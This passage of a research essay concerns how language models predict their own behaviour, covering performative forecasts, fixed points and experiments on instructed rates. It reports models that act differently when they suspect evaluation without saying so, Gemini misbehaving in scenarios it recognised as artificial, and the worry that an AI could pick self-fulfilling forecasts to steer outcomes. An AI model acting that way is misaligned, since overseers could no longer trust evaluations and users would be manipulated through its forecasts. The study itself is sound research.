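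*Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that removing general instructions to reflect from the system prompt eliminated evaluation awareness, even in capable models. An experimenter should therefore measure the original behaviour in fresh conversations that contain no question about the model's situation, and ask for forecasts in separate ones. Counting spontaneous mentions of evaluation misses any suspicion that the model acts on without writing it down. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* therefore separately measures what six open models represent internally about being evaluated and what they write about it.

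The experimenter also needs to word each assumption in several ways. In *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026), models chose one option in 4.3% of responses to one version of a problem and in 68.8% of responses to a logically equivalent version. If the experimenter told a model in a single sentence that the user is real, and its refusal rate changed by 30 percentage points, the wording alone could be responsible. The result would be more convincing if several paraphrases had similar effects and unrelated sentences of the same length had none.

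The experimenter can then measure the model's behaviour under each assumption and compare it with the model's forecast. For example, a model might refuse 60% of the time under the original prompt, 80% when the prompt calls the conversation a test, and 30% when the prompt says the user is real. If it forecast 60% for all three, it would be right about the original prompt but would have missed that its refusal rate depends on what the prompt says about the situation. If it forecast about 80% and 30% for the other two, it would have identified this dependence, which its overall forecast left out.

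But the model may not believe the prompt. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* describes a way to detect this disbelief, using a model trained to add type hints (optional labels for kinds of data) to its Python code during evaluations but not in ordinary use. If such a model still writes type hints after it is told that the user is real, it probably doesn't believe the statement. The method only works on models trained to leave this marker, and their trained response to evaluations may differ from an ordinary model's suspicions.

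## When a prediction changes the answer it predicts

If a forecast stays in the conversation, the model reads it before answering, so it becomes one of the conditions of the answer, like a hint or a sentence about who is asking. Someone who tells a model "you refuse this request 70% of the time" and then makes the request measures a different refusal rate from the one the forecast described.

Experimenters can avoid this by asking for the forecast in a separate conversation, as Naphade and colleagues did with their ethical dilemmas. A forecast made this way can be right or wrong, but it leaves the answer alone. (Training is another matter, since Blandfort and Pawar found that fine-tuning a model on its own record changes the behaviour it is learning to predict.)

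A model may give answers that match what it said earlier in the same conversation. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, asked Google's Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes was correct for a city. They then gave it advice, supposedly from another model, and let it answer again. The second prompt either showed Gemma's first answer or replaced it with "xx". Across all types of advice, Gemma changed its answer 32.5% of the time when the first answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible. When the first answer was visible and the advice was blank or agreed with it, Gemma never changed its answer.

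The visible text here was an answer, not a forecast, but a visible forecast could influence the model's answer in a similar way, which would make the forecast more likely to be correct.

### Forecasts that stay true once the model has read them

Let r(p) be the rate at which a model gives an answer after reading that it gives that answer at rate p. The forecast p is self-consistent when r(p) = p, meaning it is still correct after the model has read it.

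Suppose a model says Yes at the rate r(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p, where p is the forecast announced to it. The forecast is partly self-fulfilling, because a higher figure produces more Yes answers. If the experimenter announces 80%, the model says Yes 70% of the time. If the experimenter then announces 70% in a new conversation, the rate drops to 65%. Each correction halves the distance to 60%, which is self-consistent because 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6.

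If r is continuous, there is always at least one p where r(p) = p. The difference r(p) − p can't be negative at p = 0, because no rate is below 0, and it can't be positive at p = 1, because no rate is above 1. Since the difference is continuous, it must equal zero somewhere from p = 0 to p = 1. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends the result to questions with more than two answers. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) recounts that Grunberg and Modigliani and, separately, Simon used this theorem in 1954 to show that a public prediction can be correct even though people react to it.

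Let r(p) be the rate at which the model answers Yes after it is shown p as the forecast of that rate. If r jumps, there may be no self-consistent forecast, meaning one where r(p) = p. Suppose the experimenter tells the model to answer Yes only if it is predicted to answer No. A one-word prediction will always be wrong, because the model answers No after "Yes" and Yes after "No". A percentage doesn't help if the model treats any figure below 50% as a prediction of No and any other figure as a prediction of Yes. Then r(p) is 1 below 50% and 0 from 50% upwards. A self-consistent forecast would have to be 0 or 1, but r(0) = 1 and r(1) = 0.

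Suppose the model's rate of Yes answers falls steadily from 100% to 0% as the forecast rises from 45% to 55%. The rate changes continuously with the forecast, and a forecast of 50% is self-consistent. But a forecast of 51% would produce a rate of 40%, so a forecast is accurate only if it is very close to 50%.

The difficulty disappears if the forecast never appears in the model's context. If the model then responds to the contrary instruction 65% of the time, a forecast of 65% made in another conversation is correct.

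There can also be more than one self-consistent forecast. In Heitzig's example, a founder asks an AI system how likely her start-up is to succeed, and her investors will read the answer. Either 10% or 90% would come true if reported, so the system would be choosing the outcome by choosing which figure to report. Heitzig worries that a capable system could learn to choose outcomes it favours, and proposes that it instead report a set of probabilities determined by a fixed rule, which leaves it nothing to choose. Under certain assumptions, this set is the range from the probability with no forecast to the self-consistent value reached by repeatedly correcting the forecast. If the invented model says Yes half the time when it sees no forecast, and reacts to a range as it would to some figure within it, the report would be "50% to 60%".

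Heitzig rejects the simpler solution of asking the system what would happen if its answer had no effect. The founder will read the answer, so that question is about a situation she won't be in. With a language model, the experimenter can create that situation by keeping the forecast out of the second conversation.

Scoring the forecasts doesn't necessarily make them self-consistent either. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) considers strictly proper scoring rules, which reward honesty when a forecast has no influence on the outcome. For every such rule, the paper shows, there are cases in which the best-scoring forecast is not self-consistent, even though a self-consistent one exists. The invented model is one of these cases. Suppose the penalty is (1 − p)² after a Yes and p² after a No. The average penalty is

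r(p)(1 − p)² + (1 − r(p))p² = 0.3 − 0.1p

The self-consistent forecast of 60% receives an average penalty of 0.24. A forecast of 100% receives a lower penalty, 0.20, even though the model then says Yes 80% of the time. The higher forecast makes the answers more uniform and therefore easier to predict. A score that compares the forecast with a measured rate, like the one Zeng and colleagues use, avoids this problem because it is perfect only when the forecast equals the resulting rate, r(p) = p.

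### What models do with a stated rate

The most relevant experiments on the shape of r for real models tell a model what rate to follow. *Failure to Mix* asked eight models to answer "1" with probability p and "0" otherwise, in 100 separate calls for each value of p. When p was 45%, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "1" in 2% of calls. At 49%, the models answered "0" nearly every time, and once p passed 50% they switched to "1". Raising Gemini's temperature to its maximum made almost no difference. The measured response is therefore close to a step function, with the model nearly always giving whichever answer is supposed to be more likely.

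The step even overrides strong preferences for particular words. Gemini chose "sun" 98% of the time when the prompt gave "sun" and "moon" equal chances, but never when the prompt set "sun" at 49%.

Suppose a model says Yes 70% of the time and someone tells it so. If it reacted to this forecast as models do to these instructions, it would then say Yes nearly 100% of the time, making the forecast about 30 points too low. If the response were a perfect step function, forecasts of 0% and 100% would stay accurate after the model read them, but almost no forecast in between would.

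This is an inference, because the models were told what rates to follow and were not shown predictions about themselves. Unlike the request "Answer Yes 70% of the time", the statement "you answer Yes 70% of the time" is a description, which a model could ignore or treat as a criticism.

Jang and colleagues came closer to testing the effect of the description. They told GPT-4o how often it had given each answer, for instance that it had produced the digit 3 in 94.5% of 200 runs, and asked it to match the target distribution instead. The average total variation distance from the target fell only from 0.52 to 0.47. On a fair coin, the favoured side fell from 97.5% of calls to 80.5%, but on the three tasks with uneven targets the distance didn't change. Because the prompt combined the description with a request to correct the behaviour, the experiment can't show what the description would do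 alone. A direct test would be to tell the model a range of rates, true and false, in fresh conversations without asking for any correction, and plot the measured rate against the announced one.

The step is also less sharp in some models. Given a 70/30 target, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o each gave the same answer in every call, but Llama 3.3 70B gave its more frequent answer in 83% of calls and GPT-5.4 in 77%. GPT-5.4 did worse with three options at 50%, 30% and 20%, giving one answer in 94.5% of calls. *String Seed of Thought* (2025) reports that even frontier models give skewed results when a prompt asks for heads or tails with equal probability.

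In one task in *Failure to Mix*, the models worked out the rate themselves. A fragment of RNA matched genes A and B equally well, and the model had to assign it to one of them. Of the earlier fragments that matched only one gene, 1,000 had matched A and 1,500 had matched B. All five models reasoned that they should answer A 40% of the time, and then almost never answered A. This is closer to a self-prediction, since the rate was in the model's own text just before the answer. But the 40% was a conclusion about how often they should answer A, not a forecast of how often they would.

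### Later answers that make up for earlier ones

Models behave differently when they give several answers in one output. When asked for two answers at a rate of 49%, the models in *Failure to Mix* nearly always gave "0" first and then "1". Just above 50%, the order reversed. In both cases the second answer offset the first, bringing the average close to the requested rate.

When Gemini gave ten answers per output, its overall rate followed the requested one fairly closely, but the answers were still not independent draws. At a requested rate of 15%, most of the models usually gave exactly one "1" in ten, whereas independent draws would produce three or more "1"s in about 18% of outputs.

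Models also compensate when nobody specifies a rate. *B-score* (Vo, Taesiri and colleagues, 2025) asked models the same question 30 times in fresh conversations and 30 times in a single one. In fresh conversations, GPT-4o picked 7 as its random digit 70% of the time. In the single conversation, where it could see its earlier picks, it chose each digit about 10% of the time. On random choices among four options, the share of its most frequent answer fell from 77% to 29%. On opinion questions that share fell only from 89% to 68%, and on easy factual questions it stayed the same.

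Gemma stuck to its visible answer about a city's latitude, while GPT-4o moved away from its visible random digits. The models and prompts differed, but the type of question probably matters too, since GPT-4o treated random choices and opinions differently. The effect of a forecast might also depend on the question. Telling a model that it usually picks 7 could make it pick 7 less often, while telling it that it usually favours one side of an argument might change little or reinforce the preference. If so, r would slope downwards for some questions and upwards for others, and no single correction would work for every forecast that the model has read.

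### Acting by predicting

*A case for LLMs as Self-predictors* uses the idea of a self-fulfilling forecast to explain what it means for a model to act. The essay argues that language models predict the most coherent continuation rather than maximising a reward or utility, and that their outputs affect the world through users and software. On this account, they also come to model themselves, because training rewards them for anticipating what people expect of them.

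The essay defines the actions of such a self-predictor as beliefs that are more likely to come true because the system holds them. "I grab that glass of water" is an action if the belief reliably leads the system to grab the glass. A goal is a belief that the system considers probable and whose truth depends on its actions, such as "I will be hydrated". "The sun will rise" is not a goal because it doesn't depend on the system's actions, and "I will freeze" isn't one because the system considers it unlikely.

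In terms of r, two forecasts about the glass of water are self-consistent. The system grabs the glass if it is certain that it will, and doesn't if it is certain that it won't. The definition allows both forecasts, so something else has to explain which one the system comes to believe.

The essay acknowledges a related gap. Most Olympic athletes didn't start out expecting a medal, so "I will win a medal" wasn't yet a goal by this definition, even though it shaped how they lived. The essay suggests that they were biased towards this belief strongly enough that their other beliefs, such as those about diet and training, adjusted to fit it. A bias like this could also determine whether the system grabs the glass, but the essay offers only a prototype of the theory.

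The definition of an action is also too broad. Believing "I will be hydrated" may make it come true, but being hydrated is a consequence of drinking, not an action. An appendix therefore restricts the definition to the smallest set of self-fulfilling beliefs that contains everything the system has learned about how its beliefs control its behaviour. The author says a full mathematical model is still missing. One open question is how the parts of a predictor could predict one another without circularity.

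The essay's main example is Gemini's misbehaviour in scenarios it recognised as artificial, but that misbehaviour has other possible explanations. The instructed-rate experiments suggest that the account fits single choices better than rates. A model that writes "I will choose B" and then chooses B fits the definition, but the models that settled on choosing A 40% of the time did not then choose it at that rate.

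A reader of the essay argues in a comment that, to predict itself fully, a system has to predict the effect of its prediction, then the effect of that, and so on. Each level takes computation that the system could use for other planning, so at some point it should stop and use a rough estimate of what it would do. The reader concludes that it is usually best to allow some self-inconsistency. An efficient self-predictor would then act on slightly wrong beliefs about itself, and r(p) = p would be an ideal that real systems only approximate.
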